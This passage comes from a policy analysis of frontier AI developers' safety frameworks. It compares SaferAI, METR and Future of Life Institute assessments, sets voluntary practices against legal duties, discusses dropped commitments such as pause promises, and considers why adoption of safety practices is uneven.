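The 54% should be read with some care. It describes a composite that no company resembles, and part of it is probably scoring error, because anyone who picks the best of twelve scores will tend to pick those that the scorers set too high. Suppose all twelve policies deserved exactly 18% on every criterion and the scorers' errors were independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The composite would still come out at about 34%. But the best scores often rest on something concrete, such as G42's commitment to yearly external audits or NVIDIA's to regular safety drills, and for those the room for improvement is real. (SaferAI helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company, which came third with 24%. It disclosed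 this.)

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company that breaks detailed promises can still score well, while a careful company with a vague document scores badly. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits), although its policy had promised to share results. Companies also earn credit for including a practice even if it is poorly designed, such as a capability threshold set so high that no model would reach it.

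All twelve policies scored zero on one criterion because none promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. Practice has since gone further than the policies, as METR did not need the companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic's score is also out of date because it is based on version 2.2 of the company's policy, which still contained the promise to pause.

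### Two reviews that disagree with it

In its December 2025 survey, METR recorded which of nine common elements each of the same twelve policies contained. All twelve have some provision for accountability and for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and nine specify when or how often the company will run evaluations. METR's nine elements do not include registered forecasts, common measures, incident reports or safety cases, which is consistent with the many gaps in the adoption table.

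The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, examined companies' conduct as well as their documents. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, such as risk assessment or information sharing. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

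| Developer | SaferAI score | METR's elements (of nine) | AI Safety Index score (of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 9 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 9 | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | 9 | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 9 | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 9 | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 9 | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 8 | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 6 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | no policy | no policy | 0.88 |

Six policies contain all nine of METR's elements, but their SaferAI scores range from 18% to 34%. A legislator who checked only for these elements could not distinguish Microsoft's policy from Anthropic's.

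SaferAI and the institute rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite orders. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead, partly because its policy spells out threat scenarios, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's experts also considered research, testing and model documentation, where Google DeepMind does far more. Neither the one-point gap in SaferAI's scores nor the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the index means much.

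The index has its own weaknesses. The institute could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. One indicator rewards companies for answering the institute's survey, and another rewards them for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that call for reasons unrelated to how it tests its models.

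Some of the index's findings don't depend on the grades. No company had run a trial with human participants to measure how much its current flagship model would help someone cause harm. Anthropic's 2025 trial with 24 novices tested an earlier model. Almost no company had an independent party review its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing fitted with internal use, and it said that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

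### Adopted by choice or required by law

Companies began many of these practices before any Western law required them. OpenAI published its registered predictions for GPT-4 in March 2023 and its first misuse report in February 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share warnings in March 2025, and Anthropic published its argument for Opus 4's safeguards that May. The European Union's requirements for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's followed in January 2026.

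Later practices are harder to sort into voluntary and legally required. Anthropic's risk reports grew out of a pilot that it started before the European duties applied, but their schedule now fits the EU Code's six-monthly updates. Anthropic might continue the reports if the Code disappeared, since they are part of its voluntary policy. It covers what the law requires in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which includes how staff decide whether an event is reportable and how they meet the deadlines. OpenAI has separated its documents in a similar way.

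Of the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. The five signatories must therefore give the EU's AI Office an estimate of when their models will reach the next risk tier. The adoption table omits these estimates because outsiders can't see them.

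China introduced a reporting duty early, but its 2023 rules cover unlawful AI-generated content. Companies must remove such content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities. An official could learn from these reports how often a model produces banned text, but probably not how close an agent came to breaking into another company's network.

Some measures in the United States now fall into a third category, between voluntary adoption and legal duty. In October 2026 the Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It also assigned an official, Emil Michael, to set up a way to report them (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). On December 3 the task force and company leaders agreed that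 developers would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and mentions January dates for control standards and board reviews.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding. But a company that the Commerce Department has already forced to withdraw two models may not feel free to ignore it. For now, the audits are only promised. A deadline for hiring an auditor does not specify what the auditor may see or publish, and those terms determined how useful METR's reviews were.

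Congress may turn some of this into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models. Those evaluations would be the closest thing yet to a compulsory common measure. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The other two bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, rely on independent organisations for the testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and several new generations of models will probably exist by then.

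### Practices that companies dropped

OpenAI said it would repeat its registered predictions but never did. Its first policy, from 2023, also had a workstream for identifying new categories of risk, which Stelling and colleagues could not find in the current version. Nine of the twelve policies now score zero on looking for unknown risks and the other three score at most 10%, so the industry is further from this practice than OpenAI was in 2023.

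The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or eliminated the promise to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic in particular for having "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of xAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, and most of the changes they list are small edits. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders attack its safeguards. In August, it wrote that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted documents. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it might do so. An earlier xAI draft had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests in July. The final version, a month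 later, had no specific thresholds.

Google DeepMind changed its policy from stating that safety cases "will be updated" as the company learned more to stating that they "may be". Its older threshold for automated research included the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but the newer one refers only to "historical rates". METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If the same happened at Google DeepMind, outsiders would have had a figure to hold the company to under the old wording.

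The new version of Google DeepMind's policy also covers more risks, including manipulation and misaligned models, and some of the lost detail may have been bad. But neither company clearly explained its edits, so outsiders can't tell whether they fixed mistakes or weakened commitments. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause, which gave people who disliked the decision an argument to respond to.

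### Why adoption is so uneven

Differences in cost and effort explain little about which proposals developers have adopted. A registered forecast takes the least work of the four, since a developer that already makes forecasts internally only has to write one down and publish it, yet almost no developers have done so. Anthropic's pilot sabotage report took far more work, and the company went on to make such reports routine. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could afford any of the four proposals. Cost may matter more for smaller developers, and staff time may matter more in the weeks before a release.

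Incident reports are the most common practice, though they should be the rarest if fear of legal exposure were decisive. That fear seems to affect which incidents companies write about. Reports on how criminals misused a model make the company look vigilant and admit little fault, and OpenAI has published them since 2024. Reports on a company's own failures came later, and OpenAI's began only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Legal exposure could also explain the softer wording. xAI changed its commitments in August 2025, a month before California enacted a law that fines companies for breaking their own policies. The timing suggests a link, though xAI never gave legal exposure as its reason.

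Trade secrecy better explains the gaps in published safety cases, where Anthropic has withheld much of the evidence that METR found most informative, than the missing forecasts. Publishing a forecast would reveal something about the next model to competitors, but a company could avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast, and none is known to have done so. OpenAI and Anthropic also published loss curves in late 2026, after years of keeping such figures secret, once they wanted to argue about pacing.

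Competition is the explanation that best fits the dropped promises. Four companies have weakened their commitments to pause. All four train models at or near the frontier, and all four have had clauses that measure risk partly against competitors' models or let requirements change with competitors' behavior. If one company lowers its standard under such a clause, the others may lower theirs too. But competition does not explain the rest of the table, since Anthropic and OpenAI compete the most closely and have adopted the most proposals. Companies further behind have made some of the strongest written commitments, and they hold the top score on 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria. They may have better ideas about governance, or they may find it easy to make commitments that their weaker models will not soon trigger.

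SaferAI's scores can be used to roughly check whether methods are too immature. The best practice would score far above the median if good methods existed but companies weren't using them, while both scores would be low if nobody knew how to do the task.

| Area | Best practice across all companies | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
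| Analysing risks | 39% | 17% |

In governance, developers seem to be failing to adopt practices that already exist, such as audits and risk committees. In risk analysis, the problem seems to be more a shortage of methods, so a law that demanded more today might produce little besides paperwork. Immature methods are therefore a fair excuse for the lack of full safety cases, especially about loss of control, where the median score for planned safeguards is 6%. But they do little to justify not reporting near misses, which airlines have done since the 1970s, or not registering forecasts, which OpenAI did for GPT-4.

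For forecasts, the most likely explanation may be that a company gains almost nothing from them, since few people will notice an accurate forecast and critics will quote a wrong one for years. A regulator could change that by rewarding accuracy, for example by accepting a narrower safety margin from a developer whose past forecasts were accurate. The EU Code's rule on safety margins would allow this if someone tracked the accuracy of each developer's forecasts.
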